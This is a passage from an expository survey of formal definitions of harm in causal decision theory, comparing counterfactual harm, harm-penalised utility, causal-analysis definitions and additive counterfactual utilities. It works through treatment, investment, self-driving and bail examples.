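The proof uses the identity max{0, z} − max{0, −z} = z, which holds for any number z because one of the two terms is always zero. Let z be a patient's utility under action a minus their utility under the default. Then benefit minus harm equals z for every patient, and the average of z is the difference between the two expected utilities. We need the joint distribution to calculate the average benefit or the average harm, but only the marginal distributions to calculate their difference.

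It follows that an agent with a standard utility is indifferent to harm, in that it values two actions equally if one has more expected harm than the other and exactly that much more expected benefit.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

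Calculating the harm of each treatment requires a model of how patients respond. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. With treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With treatment 2, a patient dies only if they are allergic, which also has probability 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but the principal strata differ:

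| Share of patients who would | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| survive either way | 50% | 40% |
| survive only if treated (expected benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| survive only if untreated (expected harm) | 0% | 10% |
| die either way | 20% | 10% |

Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent. A death following treatment 1 has a counterfactual harm of 0, because anyone who dies on it would have died anyway. A death following treatment 2 has a counterfactual harm of 0.5, because half of allergic patients are robust.

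Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, but its expected harm is half that, because half of the patients it kills would have died of the disease anyway. People disagree about whether it also harmed those patients, and those who understand harm in terms of causation can say that it did.

The figure of 0.1 also depends on the assumption that allergy is unrelated to robustness. If only robust patients were allergic, treatment 2 would have a harm of 0.2 and a benefit of 0.5. If only patients who weren't robust were allergic, it would have a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, the same as treatment 1. The survival rate would be 80 per cent in every case.

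Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no evidence for this. If doctors do, harm isn't the only possible explanation. Doctors who learned to test for the allergy could give treatment 2 to the 80 per cent of patients without it, all of whom would survive, and treatment 1 to the rest. Overall survival would then be 96 per cent. So a doctor with a standard utility also has a reason to care who reacts badly to treatment 2, if there is some chance of finding out in advance.

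### Putting a price on harm

An agent that wants to avoid harm can subtract it from the person's utility. Richens and colleagues call the result the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = u(a, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, V is the standard utility. By the result about benefit and harm, the expected value of V is

E[u(d, Y(d))] + expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm.

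The agent therefore accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit.

In the example, an agent with λ = 1 scores treatment 1 at 0.8, treatment 2 at 0.7 and no treatment at 0.5. It chooses treatment 1, and this causes no extra deaths because the two treatments have the same survival rate. If treatment 1 cured 50 per cent of patients instead of 60, its survival rate would be 75 per cent. The agent would still prefer it, although five more patients in every hundred would die than with treatment 2. If only treatment 2 were available, an agent with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated, and 50 per cent of patients would survive instead of 80. Sarvet and Stensrud object to these extra deaths, though a small enough λ would avoid them.

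### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Standard utility can already express caution about risk, so one might think that a penalty for harm adds nothing. Richens and colleagues reply with an example about an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, and it can be negative. Alice's AI assistant has three options:

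- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K,
- make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever the return would have been,
- cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80.

The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1.

An assistant that maximizes expected return chooses K = 20, which returns $2,000 on average. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

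A risk-averse assistant might maximize the mean return minus λ times its variance. Multiplying the investment by K then scores 100K − 10,000λK², which is highest at K = 1/(200λ), or at K = 20 if 1/(200λ) exceeds 20. The trade scores 110 − 10,000λ and cancelling scores 80. The assistant multiplies the investment if λ is below 0.003125 and cancels it if λ is higher. It never makes the trade, even though the trade leaves Alice $10 richer whatever the market does. The trade scores badly because the assistant penalizes it for the variance of Alice's original gamble, as though the assistant had caused that variance.

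A harm-averse assistant maximizes the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. The trade causes no harm, so it scores 110 for every λ. Multiplying by K > 1 harms Alice whenever her return is negative, and the expected harm is about $8.33 × (K − 1), or $158 for K = 20. The assistant therefore chooses K = 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and the trade if λ is higher. It never cancels the investment, because cancelling returns less than the trade and has an expected harm of about $51, since Alice would often have earned more than $80.

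The two kinds of caution differ, but the risk-averse assistant looks foolish partly because it is more cautious than Alice. If Alice also judges investments by mean and variance, she would have invested only if 100 − 10,000λ was more than 80, so her λ is below 0.002. An assistant with the same λ would never cancel her investment. It would multiply it by more than 2.5, and by her own standards she should be pleased. She can object only if she thinks a loss caused by her assistant is worse than an equal loss caused by the market. That preference is understandable, but the example assumes it without arguing for it.

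Harm aversion also does not replace risk aversion. A harm-averse assistant with λ = 10 still multiplies Alice's investment by 20, even though there is a 16 per cent chance that her return will be negative and she will lose twenty times as much as she would have on the original investment.

### Can a standard utility imitate harm aversion?

A programmer could get the risk-averse assistant to make the trade by adding a bonus for it. Similarly, a doctor who maximized a standard utility would choose treatment 1 if that utility counted a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues accept that such fixes can work in a given environment, but prove that they fail in others. Their concern is machine learning, and they imagine an AI system that manages someone's health and learns from clinicians who penalize harmful treatments. The system might behave well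 until patients' responses to treatment change.

They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective, meaning whatever the agent maximizes, is strictly harmful if an agent could maximize it and still take a strictly harmful action. When the environment changes, the outcomes of actions may change in any way, and the agent may learn again from new data, but its objective stays the same. Richens and colleagues also assume that outcomes matter enough, in the sense that no action is so good that its worst outcome is at least as good as another action's best one. They prove three results:

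1. Maximizing the harm-penalised utility, for any λ above zero, is not strictly harmful in any environment.
2. If there is at least one action besides the default, maximizing the person's own standard utility is strictly harmful in some changed environment.
3. If there are at least two actions besides the default, the same is true of every objective J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the covariates and the outcome of that action.

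The first result holds because, if an agent takes a strictly harmful action, some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. That alternative has a higher harm-penalised utility, so the agent isn't maximizing harm-penalised utility.

For the second result, we choose the outcome probabilities so that the default and the other action have the same expected utility, and we make their outcomes independent. The default causes no harm relative to itself, but the other action causes some, because it turns out badly for some people for whom the default would have turned out well. An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two, so it may take the harmful one.

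We can see how the third proof works by imagining two worlds. In the first, treatments 1 and 2 are as described above. In the second, their effects are swapped, so treatment 1 saves 40 per cent of patients and kills 10 per cent who would have lived, while treatment 2 saves 30 per cent and kills nobody who would have lived. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent in both worlds. The expected value of J for a treatment depends only on its survival rate, so it is the same in both worlds. If it is higher for treatment 1, the agent avoids harm in the first world but takes a strictly harmful action in the second. If it is higher for treatment 2, the agent takes a strictly harmful action in the first world instead. If it is equal for both treatments, the agent may take a strictly harmful action in both worlds.

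### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with standard objectives "are incapable of robustly avoiding harmful actions in general". How much this should worry us depends partly on the details of the proofs.

The harm-penalising agent has an advantage in the comparison because it knows the causal model. An agent with only outcome data could not tell the two worlds apart, whatever its objective. The upper bound that Richens and colleagues fall back on would not help it either. That bound says the share of patients harmed is at most the smaller of the share who would survive untreated and the share who would die if treated. Here it is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent that used it would be indifferent between them.

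The second result also depends on exact ties. When one action has a higher expected utility than all the others, it can't be strictly harmful, because no other action does at least as well. If treatment 2 saved 81 per cent of patients and treatment 1 saved 80 per cent, a doctor who maximized survival would choose treatment 2, which would not be strictly harmful by this definition. An agent with a high λ would still object to that choice, but the theorem doesn't cover that objection.

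The proof of the third result restricts the agent to options other than simply taking the default. Without that restriction, an agent rewarded only for taking the default action would be an exception. It would always take the default, which has no harm, so it would never do anything strictly harmful. It would also be useless, since it would never give anyone a better treatment. The argument about the two worlds does apply to an agent that sometimes departs from the default for one of two equally good treatments.

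The theorems show that an agent can't reliably minimize a quantity that depends on the joint distribution by looking only at the marginal distributions, but they don't show that it should try to minimize counterfactual harm. We could instead define harm as interventionist harm, which means giving a person a lower expected utility than an alternative would. An agent that maximizes the person's expected utility never causes harm in this sense, however the environment changes. In the two worlds above, every patient has an 80 per cent chance of survival with either treatment, so nobody's prospects are worse in one world than in the other.

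Philosophers who accept the counterfactual account also disagree about this. Critics object that harm, so defined, doesn't have the moral importance people usually attach to it. Neil Feit answered in 2019 by giving the concept a more limited role in ethics, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. On either view, it is unclear why an agent should give counterfactual harm extra weight, as the penalty requires.

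### Weighing gains and losses by principal stratum

Harm-penalised utility is one example of a counterfactual utility, which may depend on the outcomes of the actions not taken as well as on the outcome of the chosen one. With two actions, we can write it as u(a, Y(0), Y(1)). Koch and colleagues point out that economists have used such utilities to describe regret, which need not involve harm. In one version, a person's utility is the money y they receive plus 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)), where y′ is what the other option would have paid and λ > 0. The added term is positive if they chose the better option and negative if they chose the worse one, and its size is greater for a loss than for an equal gain.

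When the outcome is survival, a doctor can specify a counterfactual utility by deciding how good or bad it would be to treat a patient in each principal stratum. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, do this with three numbers: a gain for saving a patient, a loss for killing one and a cost for treating anyone. Calling them g, l and c, we get the following advantages of treating a patient over not treating them:

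| Principal stratum | Y(0) | Y(1) | Advantage of treating |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| always survivor | 1 | 1 | −c |
| responder | 0 | 1 | g − c |
| harmed | 1 | 0 | −l − c |
| never survivor | 0 | 0 | −c |

The doctor doesn't know a patient's stratum, so they take the average over the strata. The cost applies to everyone, which gives

expected advantage = g P(responder) − l P(harmed) − c.

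We can rewrite this in terms of the average effect, τ. Always survivors contribute equally to the survival rates with and without treatment, so they cancel out, and τ = P(responder) − P(harmed). Substituting τ + P(harmed) for P(responder) gives

expected advantage = g τ − (l − g) P(harmed) − c.

The doctor should treat when this is positive. If l = g, the middle term disappears and the rule is to treat when g τ is greater than c, as with a standard utility. If l is greater than g, the utility is asymmetric, and treatment needs a larger average effect to make up for the patients it harms.

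In the hospital example, suppose g = 1, l = 3 and treatment has no cost. For mild patients, the average effect is 0 and a quarter are harmed, so the advantage of treating is −2/4 and the doctor withholds the drug. For severe patients, the average effect is 1/4 and nobody is harmed, so the advantage is 1/4 and the doctor gives it. The inert drug would have an advantage of 0 for mild patients, so an asymmetric utility does distinguish the two drugs.

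The same formula covers the harm-penalised utility. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, the penalised advantage of treating is τ − λ P(harmed), so g is 1 and l is 1 + λ. Ben-Michael and colleagues motivate the asymmetry with the trolley problem, in which a driver can turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. With these weights, the driver should turn if 5g is greater than l. Someone who thinks turning is wrong must therefore either count a death they cause as at least five times as bad as one they fail to prevent, or reject this kind of weighing.

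Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Starting Small*, give a life saved by treatment half the weight of a life lost to it, so they would treat everyone in a group if the treatment would save more than twice as many people as it would kill. For a trial of vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis, their best guess is that the vitamin would save 21 and kill 7. Since 21 is more than twice 7, the rule would favour treatment. If a life lost counted three times as much as a life saved, the benefit and harm would balance exactly.

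An asymmetric utility can suit one decision and not another. Koch and colleagues imagine a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Five in six people would avoid rearrest before trial if released, and six in seven would if the judge demanded bail. If the two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 1/7 of people and causes one for 5/42. For a judge who gives a rearrest that bail prevents half the weight of one that it causes, the expected utility of bail relative to release is 1/2 × 1/7 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the judge releases everyone. Koch and colleagues find this reasonable because liberty is important, whereas the same weights would be absurd in Russian roulette with the same odds.

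The example depends heavily on the independence assumption. If bail never caused a rearrest, it would prevent one for 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 of people, and the judge's sum would be 1/84, in favour of bail. A judge who cares about liberty may not need a counterfactual utility, because a standard utility can include the burden that detention places on everyone who can't pay, whether or not it leads to a rearrest.

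### Four separate payoffs

Li and Pearl (2019), in *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*, allow a different payoff for each principal stratum. In their main example, a mobile phone company is deciding which customers to offer a discount. It earns $100 from an offer to a customer who stays only because of it and loses $140 on a customer whom the offer drives away. An offer to someone who would have stayed anyway costs $60, and an offer to someone who leaves either way costs nothing. The company is comparing two groups:

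| Customers who would | Payoff | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| stay only with the offer | $100 | 30% | 20% |
| stay either way | −$60 | 45% | 5% |
| leave either way | $0 | 20% | 65% |
| leave only with the offer | −$140 | 5% | 10% |
| Expected payoff | | −$4 | $3 |

An ordinary experiment would show that the offer raises the share who stay by 25 percentage points in group 1 and by 10 in group 2. A manager who relied on these differences would choose group 1 and lose money.

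Li and Pearl identify a condition, which they call gain equality, under which an experiment is enough to calculate the expected payoff. The payoffs for the two groups of customers whose behaviour the offer changes must have the same sum as the payoffs for the two groups whose behaviour it doesn't change. Any standard utility meets this condition, because the advantages of acting are u(1, 1) − u(0, 0) and u(1, 0) − u(0, 1) for the first two groups and u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) and u(1, 0) − u(0, 0) for the other two, and both pairs have the same sum. For the utility with weights g and l, the condition is g = l.

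The phone company's payoffs violate gain equality, but only slightly, since 100 − 140 is −40 and −60 + 0 is −60. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of customers who stay with and without the offer, and H is the share the offer drives away, the expected payoff in dollars is 100p₁ − 160p₀ + 20H. For group 1 this is −5 + 20H, which is never above zero because H can't be more than 0.25. For group 2 it is 1 + 20H, which is always positive. The manager could have chosen correctly from the experiment alone, without knowing the strata. The simple comparison failed because it left out the discounts wasted on loyal customers, which a standard utility can include.

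### Capping harm

If a doctor or official finds it hard to say how many lives saved make up for one life lost, they can set a limit on harm instead. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) start from a policy already in use and look for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping expected harm below a fixed limit. They calculate expected harm under the worst assumption compatible with the marginal distributions. They take the existing policy as the default because "harm is inherently relative".

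With a survival outcome, the solution is to rank groups of patients by the gain in survival from moving them to their best treatment, divided by the largest share of the group that the move could harm. The official then moves the groups in that order until the total harm reaches the limit. In one of their examples, survival would rise from 15 to 65 per cent in the first group and from 55 to 95 per cent in the second. The first group gains 50 points and the second gains 40. But up to 15 per cent of the first group might survive only on their current treatment. In the second group, that share is at most 5 per cent, because only 5 per cent would die on the new treatment. The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the second group moves first.

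The cap on total harm and the penalty for harm both set a threshold for moving a group. An agent with harm aversion λ that assumed the worst about harm would move every group whose ratio is above λ. With λ = 5, it would move the second group but not the first. The cap sets its threshold indirectly, and that threshold depends on how many patients are in each group as well as on how bad the official thinks harm is.

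## The view that harm also requires causation

Counterfactual harm leaves out half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, because the disease would have killed them anyway. Someone who thinks the doctor harmed those patients too can say that harm depends on what an action caused, which comparing it with a default action doesn't always show.

The problem is plainer in a case of murder. Ruth poisons Leo's coffee and Leo dies. If she hadn't, Sam would have poisoned it, and Leo would still have died. Let R be 1 if Ruth uses her poison and 0 if she doesn't, with 0 as the default, and let Y be 1 if Leo lives and 0 if he dies. Then Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0, so the counterfactual harm, max{0, Y(0) − Y(1)}, is 0 even though Ruth killed Leo.

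Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. In a 2012 example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Neil Feit answers that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. Batman would have lived if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had happened. But Sam never did anything to Leo, so the other event in Leo's case would have to be something like Sam's intention, and Ruth's act alone would still count as harmless. Others revise the counterfactual account. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends one revised version, and *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes another, which gives priority to the alternatives relevant in the situation.

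The comparison can also count a withheld present as harm. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. If giving them is the default, Batman harmed Robin, although he seems only to have failed to benefit him. (Klocksiem has more recently defended the counterfactual account on this point, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) reply in *Doing Harm*.) Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by making "keep the clubs" the default, so Batman does no harm. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, they would make handing over the clubs the default, and keeping them would be harmful. The potential outcomes are the same in both stories, so something else must determine the default.

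### Five ingredients

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to solve both problems with a theory of actual causation. Such a theory tells us whether one particular event caused another, for example whether a man's smoking caused his lung cancer, as opposed to whether smoking causes cancer in general. Their definition has these parts:

1. A structural causal model with everything outside it fixed, so that every variable has a definite value. One of the variables, O, is the outcome.
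2. A utility u(o) for each outcome, usually the affected person's own.
3. A default utility d. This is a number, and it need not be the utility that any particular action would produce.
4. Actual causation. Action a rather than a′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if a and o both happened and, for some set of other variables, holding those variables at their actual values and switching the action to a′ would have produced o′. (A further condition strips irrelevant parts from causes made up of several events.)
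5. A better contrasting outcome. Action a harmed the person if u(o) is below d and a, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than some o′ with a higher utility.

If we hold no variables fixed, the fourth part reduces to the test of whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Lawyers and philosophers call this but-for causation.

To apply the definition to the poisoners, let S be 1 if Sam uses his poison and 0 if he doesn't, and let Y(r, s) be 1 if Leo lives and 0 if he dies, given Ruth's action r and Sam's action s. Leo lives if and only if neither acts, so Y(0, 0) = 1 and the other three values are 0. Sam acts if and only if Ruth doesn't, so S(1) = 0 and S(0) = 1. The simple comparison uses Y(0, S(0)) = Y(0, 1) = 0. Holding Sam's behaviour at its actual value gives Y(0, S(1)) = Y(0, 0) = 1. Ruth's act therefore caused Leo's death, and if the default utility is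 that of being alive, she harmed him.

The cannonball needs more care because it does hit Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he still dies. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball killed him. It didn't, because he was already dead. If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The answer therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. Beckers and colleagues accept this, and argue that people can't have the debate properly until they have written down a causal structure.

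In the golf clubs example, Batman's keeping the clubs is an actual cause of Robin not having them, so whether Batman harmed him depends on the default utility. If the default is the utility of having no clubs, Robin isn't below it and Batman didn't harm him. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his caddie, a new set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Robin has suffered harm. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

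The fifth part matters when nothing could have brought the person up to the default. An operation that relieves a disease only temporarily leaves the patient below the utility of being healthy, but the surgeon hasn't harmed the patient if no treatment would have done better.

### The car that steered into a fence

In another of their examples, Bob's self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but Bob is allowed 10 seconds to take control after an alert. His car steers into a safety fence instead, injuring Bob. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car, and let the default utility be 1.

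If the car had not steered into the fence, it would have hit the stationary car, and Bob would have been worse off. With "do nothing" as the default action, the counterfactual harm is zero and the benefit is 0.5. The causal definition, however, allows us to hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. If we then remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him under this definition.

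This is a strange thing to hold fixed, since the swerve is the only reason the cars didn't collide. Beckers and colleagues address this worry by defining strict harm. An action is strictly harmful if it meets the definition of harm and the alternative would not have led to something worse once everything else had responded to it. The swerve fails this second condition, so the manufacturer can admit to harming Bob and argue that doing so was justified. Bob says he would have found a way round the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the swerve was strictly harmful. The definition makes clear that they disagree about what the car could have done, though it doesn't settle their argument.

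### Degrees and probabilities of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, extend the definition to amounts. If a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}.

The action's harm is the largest such value over all alternatives. Suppose Alice eats a $100 meal in a restaurant that accepts only cash tips. Let the waiter's utility be the tip in dollars divided by 100, with a default of 0.2 for the customary $20. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because no better outcome was available. If she leaves only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

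An agent that is unsure which situation it is in can average the harm over the possible situations. Suppose a patient can have either medication, which keeps them stable with a utility of 0.5, or surgery, which cures them nine times in ten and otherwise kills them. If the default is full health, medication has an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and surgery has 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.1 instead, which are the average shortfalls from full health, but the ranking is the same. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication has no expected harm and surgery still has 0.05. Beckers and colleagues count it as a strength that the lower default can express a refusal to gamble with an outcome that is good enough. However, refusing surgery means accepting an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

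For the two treatments with equal survival rates, they take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with every other option. A patient who dies on treatment 1 would have survived on treatment 2 unless allergic to it, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, which is 20 per cent of patients. The extra four percentage points are all cases of pre-emption, in which patients are allergic to treatment 2 but would also have died on treatment 1 or untreated. If they used but-for causation instead of actual causation, treatment 2 would also harm 16 per cent.

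Average harm can also conflict with what people choose. Beckers and colleagues suppose that driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip, and that driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves it. If a slow trip has a utility of 0.9, a fast one 1 and death −1,000,000, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving fast and 0.1 for driving slowly. Most people would still rather drive fast. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the agent replace each probability with a weight. If the extra one-in-two-million risk gets a weight of zero, the weighted harm of driving fast is zero.

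That is a better description of how drivers think than a justification for a speed policy, because the deaths are just as frequent as before. Weights can also be wrong in the other direction. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues suspect that people neglect everyday risks partly because they really do prefer to live a normal life, and leave policy-makers to decide how far to follow that preference. They also add a penalty when an identifiable group suffers much more harm on average than everyone else, because summing harms doesn't account for who bears them.

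### Choosing which causal paths count

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption with what they call path-specific harm. Ruth's act affects Leo both directly and through Sam, by making his poison unnecessary. The total harm includes both paths and is zero, as before. To find the direct harm, we switch Ruth's act to the default but let Sam behave as he actually did. This again gives Y(0, S(1)) = 1, so the direct harm is 1. In general, the analyst chooses the paths along which the default action operates, keeps all other influences at their actual values, and applies the usual formula for counterfactual harm to the result.

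Richens and colleagues think we need both direct and total harm, because two cases can have the same causal model even though we judge them differently. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and will torture him to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice didn't. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to stop Eve.

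This fits the intuitions only because the analyst uses them to choose the paths. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this choice gives the analyst another way to tailor the result. Under their own definition, Bob suffers harm, but not strict harm, in both stories. They would say that anyone who wants to acquit Alice is thinking about blame rather than harm.

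### Alleged counterexamples, and what they cost

Searching through everything one might hold fixed creates its own problems. In an example by Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and an officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. He would have died whatever the officer did. But if the officer had attempted a rescue, and we hold fixed that the sharpshooter waiting for an attempt never fired, neither sharpshooter shoots and the soldier lives. On the causal definition, the officer therefore harmed him by staying on the bank. The harm is also strict, because with nothing held fixed, a rescue attempt would have turned out no worse than what happened.

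Beckers and colleagues accept that such cases are a problem for actual causation. They describe an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who does the opposite of what the officer orders, so that someone shoots the victim either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gave the order to fire, but not if he gave no order, although the causal structure is the same. They suggest that norms could separate the cases, and leave the problem to the theory of causation. But any mistake in their definition of causation carries over to their definition of harm. There is also no agreed replacement. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four prominent versions of the condition about holding variables fixed and notes that a universal definition has been elusive.

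Other counterexamples concern the default utility. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, whom she would have left alone if he had been holding a club. Eve clearly harmed Bob, so the default must be that nobody robs him. But then, on this view, Alice also harmed him by keeping her clubs. In another case, a thief steals from Bob and a kind colleague repays him before he notices. Bob ends up no worse off than the default, so on this view the thief did not harm him.

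Beckers and colleagues accept both verdicts. They use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, in which even a forest fire can harm someone. Alice caused Bob to be robbed and didn't merely leave him without clubs, but she may not deserve blame for it. This position is consistent, but it makes their definition less useful for writing laws, which is one of its purposes. They motivate the definition partly by noting that the European Union's AI Act uses the word "harm" dozens of times without defining it precisely. A law against causing harm in their sense would cover Alice but not the thief, so legislators would also need a theory of responsibility, which Beckers and colleagues say has yet to be developed.

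The definition is also hard to compute. With n other variables, there are 2ⁿ sets that one might hold fixed for each alternative action. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which no known method stays fast as the number of variables grows. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition can't handle even a simple model in which a drug's dose and effect vary continuously, because nobody can list all the possibilities. Beckers and colleagues reply that most policy questions involve few variables, that analysts can simplify the rest, and that the calculation becomes easy with but-for causation, which often suffices. But using but-for causation gives up the treatment of pre-emption, which was the main reason for using actual causation.

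### What to compare with

One approach needs a default action and the other needs a default level of utility. Neither has a general rule for choosing its default, and the candidates differ a good deal.

Doing nothing is the simplest default, and it resembles how researchers report a drug's harms relative to a placebo in trials. Relative to this default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues object that leaving patients to die would then be preferable to giving them treatment 2. That is true for an agent that only minimizes harm, but one that maximizes harm-penalised utility would still give treatment 2 unless its harm aversion was high.

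If standard care is the default, a doctor who neglects a patient does harm. When the guidelines require treatment 1 and an untreated patient dies, the expected harm is 0.6, the chance that the treatment would have worked. A passer-by with no duty to treat the same patient does no harm, because their default is to do nothing. But standard care can then never be harmful, even when a patient dies of a rare allergy to it. Richens and colleagues reply that an action is harmless only relative to itself, and that we can ask a different question by making no treatment the default. Beckers and colleagues answer that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one. They avoid the allergy problem because their default utility can be that of a healthy patient, but they leave its value to the modeller.

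The effect on the two treatments is large. The table gives the share of patients each option harms, with Richens and colleagues' assumptions about how patients respond:

| What we compare with | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| All options, default utility of being cured | 46% | 16% | 20% |

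Treatments 1 and 2 each have a survival rate of 80 per cent. Whichever one is standard care, switching to the other harms 16 per cent of patients, so a hospital that wanted to minimize harm would keep the treatment it already used.

Another candidate for the default is the normal policy, but this choice can favour whoever sets the policy. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human reader would probably have achieved. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, and that only the outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the causal definition as a way to write harm into safety specifications for AI systems, and describes the default as the expected or "normal"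 utility in the situation. That description doesn't settle whether the family's comparison or the hospital's is the right one.

The baseline could also be the person's condition before the event. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with this historical baseline, even though such baselines have trouble with drugs that only slow a fatal disease, since patients who take them still get worse.

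Moral and legal expectations fit the examples of the prepaid clubs and the waiter's tip better than the other candidate defaults. But using them makes the measure of harm depend on a view about what people owe one another. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five dying patients. They take everyone's present state of health as the default, so killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. If the default for all six were a healthy life, sparing Billy would harm five people and killing him would harm one. Most of us would reject this second default because we are sure that the hospital must not kill Billy. The definition of harm then can't also be our reason for thinking that killing him is wrong.

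## The view that limits counterfactual utility to what data can identify

Comparing a patient's outcomes under two actions requires the joint distribution of those outcomes, which no trial reveals. Standard utility avoids the problem by ignoring the outcomes of actions not taken. Koch and Imai's proposal, first circulated in 2025, lets a decision-maker care about outcomes that did not occur, but only one potential outcome at a time.

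Suppose one doctor, out of regret, subtracts 0.25 from the utility of a decision whenever the patient would have survived under the action not chosen. This penalty depends on only one potential outcome. Another doctor subtracts 0.25 whenever a patient dies with the drug but would have survived without it. This penalty for killing depends on two potential outcomes. Koch and Imai's restriction allows the penalty for regret but not the penalty for killing.

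To state the restriction exactly, let y = (y₀, y₁, …) be the list of a person's potential outcomes, one for each action. A counterfactual utility is additive if we can write it as

u(a, y) = m(y) + w₀(a, y₀) + w₁(a, y₁) + …,

with one w term for each available action. Each w term depends on the chosen action and on one potential outcome. The intercept, m(y), may combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it can't depend on the chosen action. For instance, it could express the view that it is bad for a patient to be someone the drug would kill, whatever the doctor does. Every term may also depend on the covariates. A standard utility is the special case in which the only term left is the one for the outcome of the chosen action.

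### Why only additive utilities work

A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, that chooses an action for each patient based on their recorded covariates. Assuming consistency, ignorability and a finite utility, Koch and Imai prove that the difference in expected utility between any two policies is identifiable if and only if the utility is additive.

One direction follows from adding up probabilities. If everyone with covariates x receives action a, the expected utility is

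E[m(Y) given X = x] + Σₖ Σ_y wₖ(a, y) P(Y(k) = y given X = x),

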